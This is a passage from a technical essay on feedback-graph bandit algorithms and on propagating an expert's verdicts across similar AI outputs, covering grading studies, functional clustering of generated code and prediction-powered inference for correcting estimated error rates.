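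The solicitor's notes could produce this pattern if she always mentions a related answer when it is wrong but sometimes forgets to when it is right. More notes of the same kind wouldn't correct the bias.

Without guaranteed self-loops, the learner may be unable to learn. Cohen and colleagues describe a game with two actions. The first always has a loss of 1/2, and the second has a loss of 1 in either 3/8 or 5/8 of rounds and 0 in the rest. The adversary arranges the edges so that, whichever action the learner chooses, it sees a loss of 0 for the second action 3/8 of the time, sees a loss of 1 equally often, and does not see that action's loss in the remaining quarter. Every round's graph is strongly observable, yet the learner can never tell which action is better, so its worst-case regret is at least T/16.

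### Eliminating actions without a graph

In both constructions, the losses come from fixed distributions, and the learner fails because the edges depend on the losses. Cohen and colleagues therefore also study a stochastic game in which the adversary fixes all the graphs before the losses are drawn at random. An average of the observed losses is then reliable, even if the learner sees some actions much more often than others.

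Their algorithm works in phases. It starts with all K actions and a target accuracy of 1/4, and each phase has three steps:

1. Observe every remaining action often enough to estimate its average loss to within the target accuracy.
2. Eliminate every action whose estimate is more than twice the target accuracy above the lowest estimate.
3. Halve the target accuracy.

A procedure called AlphaSample shortens the first step. It chooses an action uniformly at random from those it hasn't yet observed, crosses off every action that the choice reveals, and repeats this until none are left. In the five-action graph, this takes 2.75 rounds on average, compared with five for choosing every action once. A learner that knew the graph would need only two rounds, one for action 3 and one for action 5.

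The procedure doesn't need to know α, but α limits how long it takes. By Turán's theorem, a random choice reveals on average at least 1/(2α) of the remaining actions. With 1,000 actions and α = 20, the first choice reveals at least 25 actions on average, and after about 280 choices fewer than one is left on average. Estimating all the losses to within Δ therefore takes on the order of α/Δ² rounds, ignoring logarithms. As in the bandit game, this leads to regret of order √(αT). If the gaps between the actions are fixed, regret instead grows with the logarithm of T and depends only on the roughly α actions with the smallest gaps.

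The algorithm eliminates actions slowly in practice. With 20 groups of 50 actions, each call to AlphaSample takes only 20 rounds, but the first phase makes about 600 calls and each later phase makes about four times as many as the one before. The algorithm therefore completes only two phases in 100,000 rounds, after which it guarantees only that the remaining actions are within 0.5 of the best.

The same approach still gives √(αT) regret on strongly observable graphs with missing self-loops. On weakly observable graphs, the learner can explore uniformly and then commit to the action with the lowest average loss, which gives K^(1/3) T^(2/3) regret.

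### Edges that appear at random

It is very pessimistic to assume that an adversary coordinates every edge with the losses. In a sensor network, for example, whether one sensor receives another's reading may depend on the weather or battery levels. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) keeps the losses adversarial but lets each edge appear independently in every round with its own fixed probability. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the edges from the action it chose.

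As with noisy edges, the learner can ignore the edges below a threshold s, which here applies to their probability. If the remaining graph is strongly observable and has independence number α(s), the regret is of order

√(α(s)T/s),

ignoring logarithms, and the best threshold is the one that minimises α(s)/s.

The earlier example had 1,000 actions, with edge qualities of 0.5 within groups of 50 and 0.1 between groups. Suppose these values are instead the probabilities that an edge appears, and self-loops always appear. The ratio α(s)/s is 1,000 for s = 1, 40 for s = 0.5 and 10 for s = 0.1. It is smallest at s = 0.1, so the learner should use every edge. Over 100,000 rounds, the rate is 1,000, compared with 2,828 for noisy edges. Rare edges are more useful than noisy ones because each observation is exact. It takes about ten attempts to get one exact observation from an edge with a probability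 of 0.1, but about 100 to get equivalent information from an edge of quality 0.1.

If the self-loops are rare, it may be better to ignore them and accept the rate for weakly observable graphs, which becomes (δ(s)/s)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Suppose 1,000 actions reveal their own losses only 1% of the time, while a hub action always reveals every loss. Over a million rounds, the rate is about 316,000 when relying on the self-loops and 10,000 when exploring with the hub. Esposito and colleagues prove that the better of the two rates, each with its best threshold, is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

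Their algorithm first plays all the actions in turn and counts how often each edge appears. Once its estimates are good enough, it fixes a threshold s, drops the edges whose estimated probability is below s, and runs an ordinary feedback-graph algorithm on the rest, treating each block of rounds as a single round. If blocks last about 1/s rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, every remaining edge is likely to appear at least once per block. There are then sT blocks, whose losses can be 1/s times as large, so the regret is (1/s)√(α(s)sT) = √(α(s)T/s).

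Counting edges can take more rounds than the game has. In the example with 1,000 actions and 100,000 rounds, the algorithm's formula requires about 1,100 trials of each action before it accepts even an edge that always appears, which would take over a million rounds. A charity with a good similarity measure could start from a rough graph instead, but this guarantee wouldn't cover errors in that graph.

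### Graphs that depend on the prompt

Two answer templates may always agree on questions about notice periods but contradict each other on questions about deposits. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees information about the round, called the context, before it chooses an action. For the charity, the context would be the tenant's question. Regret then compares the learner with the best action for each context instead of the single best action for the whole game.

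If every question is new, the learner can't treat each one separately. In *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs*, Zhang, Vrousgou and colleagues (2023) assume that the learner has a set of candidate functions, each predicting the loss of every action in every context, and that one of them gives the correct average losses (realisability). The learner sees the context and the graph before choosing an action.

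SquareCB.G predicts the losses with a standard regression method, then sets the probability of each choice to allow for errors in those predictions. For each possible set of true losses, it calculates the round's expected regret minus a multiple of the squared prediction errors that the learner would expect to observe. It selects the probabilities that minimize the largest value of this difference. A bad choice is therefore acceptable if it would expose a large prediction error, because the regression method can then correct the error. The graph helps because one choice can test several predictions.

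With N candidate functions, the regret is of order √(αT ln N) on strongly observable graphs, ignoring other logarithms. For a million functions, α = 20 and 100,000 rounds, this is about 5,300. On weakly observable graphs, the main term is (δ ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3). If the graphs change, the bound for strongly observable graphs again uses the average of α. The number of contexts doesn't appear in either bound, because the correct function applies to all of them. For the charity, one of the candidate functions would have to give the true error rate of each template on each question, which is a strong assumption. Zhang and colleagues note that their method can be extended to functions that are only approximately right.

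*Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by most of the same researchers, then removed the need to see the graph first. It adds a second set of functions that predict the probability of each edge, and again assumes that one of these functions is correct. The algorithm uses the predicted graph as if it were the real one.

This works only if the learner uses a suitable measure of error for its edge predictions. Suppose it predicts a probability of 0.02 for an edge that never appears, and 0.52 for an edge that appears half the time. The squared error is 0.0004 in both cases, but the first mistake is more serious because the learner may rely on an observation that never comes. The analysis therefore divides the squared error by the sum of the predicted and true probabilities, which gives 0.02 for the first edge and about 0.0004 for the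 second. The algorithm trains its edge predictions with log loss, a standard measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, because this keeps the total of these values small.

If the learner sees the whole graph after each round, the average of α over the rounds still determines the regret. If the learner sees only the edges from its own choice, the bound uses the largest α that the candidate functions allow.

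Zhang and colleagues tested the 2024 algorithm on auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A losing bidder learns the winning bid and knows that any bid below it would also have lost. A winning bidder can work out the result of any higher bid. The independence number is therefore at most 2, however many bids are possible. On two synthetic datasets and one from eBay, each with 5,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than one that ignored the extra feedback. It also beat a greedy algorithm that always chose the bid with the lowest predicted loss. However, the highest competing bid alone determines the entire graph in these auctions. Predicting which of 1,000 answers resemble each other for a new question is likely to be much harder.

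Wen, Han and Zhou (2024), in *Stochastic contextual bandits with graph feedback*, assume that each choice reveals its neighbours' rewards under every context, rather than assuming anything about how rewards depend on the context. This feedback is realistic in some auctions, where a bidder who knows the competing bid can work out what each bid would have earned for an item of any value.

Here the independence number α can be too small to describe the difficulty. The chain of 100 routes, where each route reveals all the shorter ones, has α = 1, but its largest set without a cycle has 100 members. The adversary can present contexts one after another and make a longer route the main contender each time, so exploring the earlier contenders reveals nothing about the later ones. Choosing a longer route early would reveal more, but in a long game this adds too much regret. With M contexts, the rate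 for the chain is √(MT) until M reaches 100. Over a million rounds, ten contexts raise it from 1,000 to about 3,162.

For a general graph, Wen and colleagues define a number that equals α when there is one context and grows to the size of the largest set without a cycle as contexts are added. On undirected graphs, α equals that size, so additional contexts don't raise the rate. This would help with similarity graphs, whose edges usually run both ways, but the result assumes that feedback covers every context. That assumption rarely holds for the charity, because a solicitor who checks an answer for one tenant doesn't find out whether it would be right for every other tenant.

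### When the environment reacts

An adaptive adversary can change the losses in response to the learner's earlier choices, which the settings so far have not allowed. Ordinary regret can then be badly misleading.

Suppose the charity can send careful answers or quick ones. After a careful answer, the next question is easy, and either kind of answer to it has a loss of 0.2. After a quick answer, the tenant comes back confused, and either kind of answer to the next question has a loss of 0.8. A charity that always sends quick answers loses about 0.8 per round. Careful answers would have done no better on the questions it received, so its ordinary regret is zero. But if it had sent careful answers from the start, it would have lost only about 0.2 per round, or about 6,000 less over 10,000 rounds.

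Policy regret counts this difference. It compares the learner's total loss with the loss that the best single action would have had if the learner had used it in every round, including the effect on the environment. If fₜ(I₁, …, Iₜ) is the loss in round t after the choices I₁ to Iₜ, the policy regret is

Σₜ fₜ(I₁, …, Iₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ fₜ(i, …, i).

No learner can keep policy regret low against an adversary with unlimited memory. For example, the adversary could toss a coin to pick one of two possible first choices, then assign a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner made that choice and 0 if it made the other. The learner makes the wrong first choice half the time, and nothing it does afterwards can reduce the loss.

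*Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) assumes that each loss depends only on the learner's current action and previous m actions. Its algorithm divides the game into batches of b rounds, plays one action throughout each batch, and gives Exp3.G the average losses. After the first m rounds of a batch, the previous m actions are all the same as the current one, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always played that action.

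The best batch length b balances two sources of regret. On a strongly observable graph, ignoring logarithms and the graph numbers, Exp3.G plays T/b long rounds with losses up to b times as large, so its regret is b√(T/b), or √(bT). The first m rounds of each batch add at most mT/b in total. For small m, the best b is about T^(1/3), and the total regret is of order T^(2/3). On a weakly observable graph, Exp3.G's regret is b(T/b)^(2/3), the best b is about T^(1/4), and the total is of order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 31,600.

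The T^(2/3) rate is optimal for strongly observable graphs, even under full information with a memory of one round. In Feng and Loh's lower bound, the learner's loss in each round is the loss its previous action had in the previous round, plus 1 if the learner switches actions. That earlier loss is the same whichever action the learner chooses now, so seeing all the current losses tells it only about the action it already took, and the game is as hard as a bandit game with switching costs. They left open whether any weakly observable graph requires T^(3/4), but found an algorithm that achieves T^(2/3) in the revealing-action game with switching costs.

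The guarantee weakens as the memory m grows. For strongly observable graphs, the same calculation gives regret of order m^(1/3) T^(2/3), so a memory of 1,000 rounds raises the rate over a million rounds from 10,000 to 100,000. This setting might fit tenants who ask a follow-up question the next day, but it might not fit an AI model that its developers retrain on the verdicts, because an early choice could affect every later answer.

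## Whether similar outputs deserve the same verdict

When developers retrain a model on the solicitor's verdicts, they may include propagated verdicts, which the charity gave to unreviewed answers because they resembled reviewed ones. If they do, every false edge (an edge between two answers whose true verdicts differ) can put a wrong verdict into the training data. The theory does not determine how common false edges are.

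High agreement between neighbours can be misleading when most outputs are right. If 85% of a model's answers are right, two answers picked at random have the same verdict 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. About three quarters of the edges in a random graph would join answers with the same verdict, but only 15% of a wrong answer's neighbours would also be wrong. A solicitor who finds an error wants to know which other answers share it, so in a useful graph that 15% would have to be much higher.

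### Grading short answers in groups

Teachers of large online courses have a similar problem. In *Powergrading*, Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende (2013) collected 698 answers to each of ten questions from the United States citizenship test. The answers were usually a few words long, and three graders marked them right or wrong.

To measure similarity, Basu and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of answers to other questions. The classifier used features such as shared words, shared letters and length to estimate the probability that two answers belonged together. Their program divided the answers to each question into ten clusters, each with five subclusters. A teacher could mark an entire cluster at once and then correct the mark for a subcluster or a single answer.

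They tested this with a simulated teacher who always took the action that corrected the most grades. After three actions, and without an answer key, the simulated teacher needed about 37 more on average to reproduce a real grader's marks exactly. About 40 actions thus replaced 698. Clusters from a standard topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, left about 79 actions instead of 37. The results varied widely between questions:

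| Question | Different answers | Marked right by each grader | Actions left for each grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the first ten amendments called? | 57 | 651, 652, 651 | 10, 9, 10 |
| Who becomes President if the President and Vice-President cannot serve? | 157 | 416, 425, 409 | 16, 18, 15 |
| Why do some states have more Representatives? | 395 | 645, 649, 652 | 27, 23, 22 |
| What did the Declaration of Independence do? | 586 | 587, 587, 492 | 87, 96, 154 |

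The question about the presidency is the best evidence that the clusters separated right answers from wrong ones. About 40% of its answers were wrong, so marking them all right would have left around 280 mistakes. For the Declaration of Independence, the third grader was stricter than the other two and needed many more corrections, so whether an edge between two answers is correct can depend on the expert.

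Each remaining action corrects at least one answer, so a teacher who stopped after three actions would leave at least 37 answers, or 5%, wrongly graded or ungraded. The simulation is also optimistic because the simulated teacher knew every grade in advance and never had to read through a cluster to find the exceptions.

Brooks, Basu and colleagues (2014), in *Divide and Correct*, tested the idea with 25 teachers, who each graded both with clusters and with an ordinary list. With the clusters, they graded substantially faster and gave more feedback. According to slides from Microsoft Research (2014), 21 of the 25 preferred the clusters. In the slides' one worked example, grading speed rose from 6 answers a minute to 21, a factor of 3.5, which is much less than the factor of 17 in the simulation.

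Teachers can also help form the clusters. *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring* moves some of the human effort to earlier steps, such as marking pairs of answers that do or don't belong together. This raised kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.504 to 0.566, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

Basu and colleagues also found that, as they added answers, the share with no similar answer fell to 2–3%, while the share with no exact match levelled off at about 40%. If the 2–3% share held at 10,000 answers, only 200 to 300 would need their own review because nothing similar existed. The rest could share reviews, but there would still need to be enough to cover them all.

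### Passing comments between student programs

Programs are longer than these answers, but a computer can run them, which gives another way to measure similarity. Piech, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Program Embeddings to Propagate Feedback on Student Code*, used this to spread comments across student programs, written for three assignments, that moved an agent around a grid. The researchers ran each program and its parts from many starting positions, then trained a neural network to predict the results. A second network combined what the first had learned about the parts with the program's structure, so the comparison could also reflect style.

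From 500 labelled programs per assignment, the method reached many more at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of the propagated comments were right:

| Assignment | Different programs | Programs reached per labelled one |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of Code puzzle | 210,918 | 214 |
| First Stanford assignment | 6,674 | 12 |
| Fourth Stanford assignment | 63,820 | 45 |

The multiplier depends heavily on how many programs there are. For the first Stanford assignment, it could not have been much above 12, because there were only about 12 unlabelled programs for each labelled one.

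These comments came from a complex script instead of teachers. That made it possible to check the results on every program. But a script applies its rules more consistently than people do, so human comments might be harder to spread to similar programs.

The method also left many comments unassigned to keep its precision at 90%. On the fourth Stanford assignment, the most difficult of the three, it found 33% of the comments that applied. It found 44% of comments about what a program does, 31% of those about strategy and 8% of those about style. Edges that work for one kind of verdict may therefore be of little use for another.

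Piech and colleagues also tried connecting programs with similarly structured code, measuring similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. On the fourth assignment, the precision of this method never exceeded 43%, and at that level it found only 1.3% of the comments.

Labelling the program at the centre of each cluster worked much better than labelling programs chosen at random. Labelling the most common programs did worse than either, because those programs were all much alike. A greedy search for a dominating set avoids choosing such similar programs, since a second program that covers the same neighbours as the first adds no coverage.

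### Grouping AI-written programs by what they do

*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) grouped AI-written programs by behaviour alone. For each task, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, two models from 2024, each wrote 50 programs, and GPT-4o also wrote test inputs. The method ran every program on every input and put two programs in the same group only if all their outputs matched, so it did not need the correct outputs.

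The method was designed to find correct programs without an expert. It returned a program from the largest group if that group held a large enough share of the 100 programs, and otherwise gave no answer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests, about 65% of the original programs were wrong. With one threshold for that share, the method answered 36.8% of the tasks with an error rate of 2%. With a stricter threshold, it answered 15.6% and made no errors.

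The second result is uncertain because it covers only about 33 tasks. A method with a true error rate of up to 9% would have at least a 5% chance of getting all of them right. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also tuned the thresholds to reach these error rates, so error rates on new tasks could be higher.

They then examined the tasks where the largest group failed. The task counts for each category are derived from their results for 219 tasks. The last column gives what an expert would learn about the rest of a group by checking one program in it, if the tests were thorough.

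| Reason for failure | Tasks | What checking one program shows |
|---|---|---|
| too slow | 52 | the others give the same outputs, but may be faster or slower |
| incomplete, or a one-line mistake | 22 | the others are wrong too |
| wrong algorithm | 17 | the others are wrong too |
| missed a constraint in the task | 14 | the others are wrong too |
| several different outputs are acceptable | 7 | nothing about right programs in other groups |

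The size of a group is evidence of correctness only if wrong programs are wrong in different ways. *UCoder* (2025), which trains a model on its own programs, relies on the same idea: "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". This failed on the 14 tasks with a missed constraint, where many programs overlooked the same constraint and agreed with each other. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe left those tasks out, the share of tasks they could answer without errors rose from 15.6% to 27.3%.

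A more accurate model does not necessarily solve this. GPT-4.1 was right on about 66% of the tasks and GPT-4o on 37%. When each model answered a share of the tasks roughly equal to its accuracy, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer on 9.5% of all tasks and GPT-4o on 4.1%. The comparison is loose because GPT-4.1 answered far more tasks.

Shared misunderstandings are much less of a problem when an expert reviews the groups. If 40 programs overlook the same constraint and give the same outputs, they form a group whose members are all wrong, and checking one of them reveals this. Even if these programs are the majority, the edges between them are correct because they all deserve the same verdict. Expert review only requires the members of each group to share a verdict, which is a weaker assumption than the one in *UCoder*.

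The edges can still be false if the tests are too few. Suppose two programs behave differently on a fraction δ of inputs. The probability that m random tests all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)^m.

If two programs differ on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests miss the difference 37% of the time, and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time. If they differ on only 0.1% of inputs, 300 tests miss it 74% of the time. Many serious bugs affect only rare inputs, such as an empty list, so random tests can leave a correct program and a faulty one in the same group. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes an approach by Sharma and David that uses symbolic execution to search for inputs on which two programs differ. Symbolic execution is a technique for analysing the paths a program can take.

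Comparing outputs also misses anything the tests don't measure. In the 52 tasks with slow programs, the method could not distinguish fast solutions from slow ones. A company that reviews pull requests also cares whether the code is secure and easy to maintain, and two programs with identical outputs can differ in both.

### Similar wording, different verdicts

Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that embeddings are a poor basis for grouping code. Changing "<" to "<=" can make a correct program fail every test while barely changing its embedding, and two correct programs with different structures can have very different embeddings. They give this as a reason to run the programs, but they did not measure how often it happens. Their 22 tasks with incomplete programs or one-line mistakes still show that small faults are common enough to matter.

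The short answers are direct evidence of the same problem. Basu and colleagues looked at 313 answers that their similarity measure graded differently from all three graders. The measure accepted 89 wrong answers because they resembled the answer key. For example, "speaker of the senate" shares most of its words with "speaker of the house", the right answer to the question about the presidency. The measure rejected the other 224 answers, which were right but unusually worded, such as "become our own country" for declaring independence.

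These two kinds of error have different consequences when a graph is used to apply a solicitor's verdict to similar answers. Accepting "speaker of the senate" is like adding a false edge, which produces a wrong verdict. Failing to recognise a paraphrase is like leaving out a true edge, which only means the answer needs another review. A charity that worries most about bad advice should therefore require close similarity, even if it loses many true edges.

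Grading by a similarity measure can also be less accurate than giving every answer the same verdict. Basu and colleagues compared each answer with the answer key using latent semantic analysis, an older technique that represents texts by the words that tend to occur together. This method graded 82.5% of the answers correctly. Marking every answer right would have scored 84.6%, and their trained classifier scored 92.9%. The classifier used the older measure as one of its features, so the gain came from combining it with other features and training on examples of answers that belong together.

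Text similarity works better when the label describes a text's subject. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) groups security questions by meaning, has a language model label each cluster, and gives further questions the labels of their nearest neighbours. Compared with having the model label every question separately, this used roughly half as many tokens and took about a third less time. An AI judge rated the consistency of the cluster labels at 4.7 and that of the separate labels at 4.8.

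This is encouraging for sorting outputs by subject, but outputs on the same subject can deserve different verdicts. "The landlord must give two months' notice" and "the landlord need not give two months' notice" contradict each other, yet both belong under "notice periods". Two mathematical proofs can differ in only one line, and that line can decide whether the proof is valid. Unlike a program, a written proof or legal advice has no outputs that a computer can compare, so finding the differences that matter requires reading the text.

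### Using a language model to build the edges

A language model can do some of this reading. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can match criticisms of scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the papers' human reviewers and three AI models. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms, which made 3,868 judgments in total, at about seven minutes each.

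Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if they had the same target and the same complaint. If one reviewer objected to the missing error bars in a figure and another to its colours, the criticisms had the same target but were not similar.

Kim and colleagues tested the similarity judge, GPT-5.4, on 164 pairs. The 94 dissimilar pairs came from criticisms that scientists had listed as unique to one reviewer. Kim and colleagues matched the 70 similar pairs themselves, so only the dissimilar pairs are based on the scientists' judgments. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs and missed 9 of the 70 similar ones, for an accuracy of 92.7%. Five other language models had accuracies between 89.0% and 92.7%.

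Two embedding models did clearly worse, at 77.4% and 80.5%, even though Kim and colleagues had chosen the models' thresholds on the same 164 pairs used to test them. But the language models had the advantage of also receiving the paper's text and figures.

The judge made three false matches in 94, but the error rate among the resulting edges also depends on how many pairs are really similar. In the test set, 43% were. Kim and colleagues estimate that only 3.4% are among criticisms by two human reviewers of the same paper. Nearly all of those pairs could therefore be falsely matched, which raises the error rate among the edges. The last column of the table applies the judge's error rates to their estimates and does not come from their paper.

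| Pairs | Really similar | False matches as a share of all matches |
|---|---|---|
| test set | 42.7% | 5% |
| criticisms by two different AI models | 20.9% | 12% |
| one human and one AI criticism | 5.1% | 41% |
| criticisms by two different humans | 3.4% | 51% |

The figures for the rarer kinds of match are very uncertain. Three errors in 94 pairs are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 9%. Across that range, anywhere from about a sixth to all of the matches between human criticisms could be false. The test set also contained no pairs of human criticisms, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the judge's error rates applied to them too.

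Even a low false-match rate can add many false edges to a similarity graph for a large batch. A batch of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs, most of which are probably dissimilar, so a false-match rate of 1% would add thousands of false edges. It is better to check a random sample of the edges the model has drawn than a balanced set of similar and dissimilar pairs, which would reveal little about how many of those edges are false.

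The study also shows how often criticisms with the same target make the same point. Among pairs of criticisms from two different AI models, 41% had the same target, and half of those made the same criticism. Among pairs of one human and one AI criticism, 20% had the same target, and a quarter of those made the same criticism. A graph based on target alone would connect all the same-target pairs, including those that made different criticisms.

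On the other hand, the AI models repeated each other about six times as often as the human reviewers did. This makes a panel of AI reviewers less varied, but one expert check could cover more AI criticisms than human ones. The same may be true of other AI outputs, where many systems or attempts produce nearly the same answer.

### What agreement between neighbours can show

A match in this study means that two criticisms make the same point, not that both are right or both are wrong. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts on similar criticisms agreed. The agreement rate could be calculated from their data, because scientists judged all the criticisms and GPT-5.4 compared them in pairs. By their estimates, there are about 2,800 similar pairs from different reviewers.

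Scientists considered 84.4% of AI criticisms correct when a human reviewer had made a similar one and 81.8% when none had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two reviewers who agree may share a misunderstanding, just as the programs with a missed constraint shared an error, so agreement is a poor substitute for an expert's verdict.

Expert verdicts are not entirely reliable either. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time. Because they judged most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1 because kappa is often low when nearly all verdicts are the same. AC1 was 0.82, which counts as almost perfect agreement.

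Whichever measure is better, disagreement between experts limits what any test of edges can show. On material like this, two experts judging identical copies of an output would still give different verdicts about 14% of the time. A graph whose neighbours agree 84% of the time could be nearly perfect or little better than random, depending on how many outputs are right and how consistently the experts judge them. One expert judging both outputs would give more consistent verdicts, but might make the same mistake on both.

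None of the studies described here used a feedback-graph algorithm to choose which model outputs experts should review. They tested parts of the idea separately, mostly whether grouping items saves work or whether a program can recognise similar items. The reduction in reviews predicted from a small domination number is therefore still theoretical, and its size in practice depends on false edges, which these studies measured only indirectly.

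### Predicting scores from a few tests

Researchers who compare AI models use similarity in a less demanding way. Running a model on every benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is expensive, so they run it on a few and predict its scores on the rest. *SimBA* (2025) selects representative datasets using the scores of 80% of the models, then predicts the other models' scores on the remaining datasets. Adding representative datasets generally reduced the error, but by less each time. Predictions were consistently accurate for MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions whose parts have closely related scores.

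*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies when such predictions go wrong, across 133 benchmarks. The causes it considers include too few observed scores and a lack of closely related benchmarks, and similar problems can arise in a similarity graph. It also uses disagreement between several predictors as a warning that a prediction may be unreliable. A charity could similarly ask for another review when an answer's neighbours have different verdicts.

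These methods usually compare models that have answered the same questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) also uses stored answers to different questions by comparing their embeddings. It proves that its approach needs no more new answers than methods restricted to shared questions, and tests budgets of one and eight questions per model and task.

Predicting a score is easier than predicting a verdict on each answer, because two models with the same score can make different mistakes. Errors from false edges can also cancel out in the score. If propagation marks 50 wrong answers as right and 50 right answers as wrong in a batch of 1,000, the estimated error rate is correct, but 100 tenants' answers have the wrong verdict.

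## Correcting propagated verdicts with random reviews

Errors from false edges don't always cancel out. If wrong answers tend to resemble right ones, propagation makes a batch look better than it is. The charity can measure the average error with a random sample of reviews and then correct its estimate of how many answers are wrong.

### The corrected average

Suppose the charity has 10,000 answers with propagated verdicts, and 800 of these verdicts, or 8%, are "bad". The solicitor then reviews 400 answers picked at random. She finds that 12 of the answers marked good are bad, and that 4 of those marked bad are good. Propagation therefore understated the number of bad answers in the sample by 8 out of 400, or 2 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 8% + 2% = 10%. In general, with bad counted as 1 and good as 0,

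corrected average = average propagated verdict over all outputs + average of (expert verdict − propagated verdict) in the sample.

If the solicitor reviewed all 10,000 answers, the second term would equal the difference between the true rate and the propagated rate, so the formula would give the true rate. In a random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the second term still equals that difference on average over possible samples. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however many edges are false and even if all the errors go in the same direction.

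The corrected estimate is also more precise than one from the 400 reviews alone. The difference between the two verdicts is 1 in 3% of the sample, −1 in 1% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. Without the propagated verdicts, the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the standard error 1.5 points. The charity would need about 900 reviews to match the corrected estimate's precision without them, or about 500 more. Propagation therefore saves work here only if producing the propagated verdicts took fewer than about 500 reviews.

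The 400 reviews have to be separate from the ones the charity propagated. The charity selects the answers in a dominating set for their resemblance to many others, so they are not a random sample. And if an answer's own review determined its propagated verdict, the two would always agree and the correction would be zero. When reviews are too scarce for two separate sets, the charity can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), which divides the reviews into several parts and checks each part against predictions based on the others.

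### From surveys to language models

Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The method was intended for scientists with many machine-learning predictions, for example of protein structures, and few laboratory measurements. It makes no assumptions about how the predictions arise, so it also works for verdicts propagated through a graph.

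Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than the reviews alone. If the charity's graph were random, so that the 8% of answers marked bad were unrelated to the 10% that are bad, the standard error would be 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 from the reviews alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every prediction by a weight estimated from the data. For a random graph, the best weight is 0, which leaves only the reviews. In the charity's example, the best weight is about 0.84, and the 400 reviews then give an estimate as precise as about 950 reviews would alone.

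Researchers now use the method to evaluate language models, where the predictions usually come from another language model acting as a judge. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested it on six sets of machine translations. They compared pairs of translation systems using 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 more scored only by an automatic method. Scores from a language model alone gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, but these contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those based on human scores alone.

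Gao and colleagues also show that the share of human scores saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic scores. When two systems are compared, the relevant correlation is between the score differences. In the charity's example, the correlation between the expert and propagated verdicts is 0.76, so the charity saves about 58% of the expert reviews.

The savings are smaller if the judge is no better than the model it judges. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no correction of this kind can then save more than half of the expert labels, and they found even smaller savings in their experiments. The charity's propagated verdicts are wrong 4% of the time and its answers 10% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply. If the propagated verdicts were also wrong 10% of the time, with equal numbers of errors in each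 direction, 400 reviews would be worth only about 500.

The correction also needs enough reviews to find some disagreements. The solicitor disagrees with only 4% of the charity's propagated verdicts, so 15 reviews would show no disagreement more than half the time, and the charity would wrongly conclude that the verdicts were perfect. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the corrected tests kept their error rates under control even when several judge biases combined. It sets 15 labelled items as the minimum for reporting corrected results at all, but the charity would need far more because its disagreements are so rare.

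### Reviewing where errors are likely

A random sample does not have to give every output the same chance of review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, review outputs more often where they expect larger prediction errors. They then divide each observed difference by the probability of reviewing that output. This importance weighting, which Exp3.G also uses, keeps the estimate unbiased.

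Suppose 2,000 of the charity's answers have only weak edges, and 16% of their propagated verdicts are wrong. The other 8,000 have close neighbours, and 1% of their verdicts are wrong. The best probability of reviewing an answer is proportional to the square root of its group's error rate, so the solicitor should review answers with weak edges at four times the rate of the others. That means about 200 reviews from each group. The standard error falls from 1.0 to about 0.8 points. With equal probabilities, reaching the same standard error would take 625 reviews instead of 400.

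If the charity guessed wrong and gave the answers with close neighbours four times the chance of review, the standard error would rise to 1.7 points, which is worse than ignoring the propagated verdicts. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their probabilities with equal ones. A half-and-half mixture would lower the error to 1.2 points. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers another protection against unreliable estimates of uncertainty. On survey, census and protein data, Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, but those datasets don't include language model outputs.

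### What the average leaves out

The corrected rate of 10% implies about 1,000 bad answers. The sample suggests that about 300 of these are among the 9,200 marked good, but the solicitor has found only 12 of them. The correction does not help a tenant who receives one of the bad answers still marked good.

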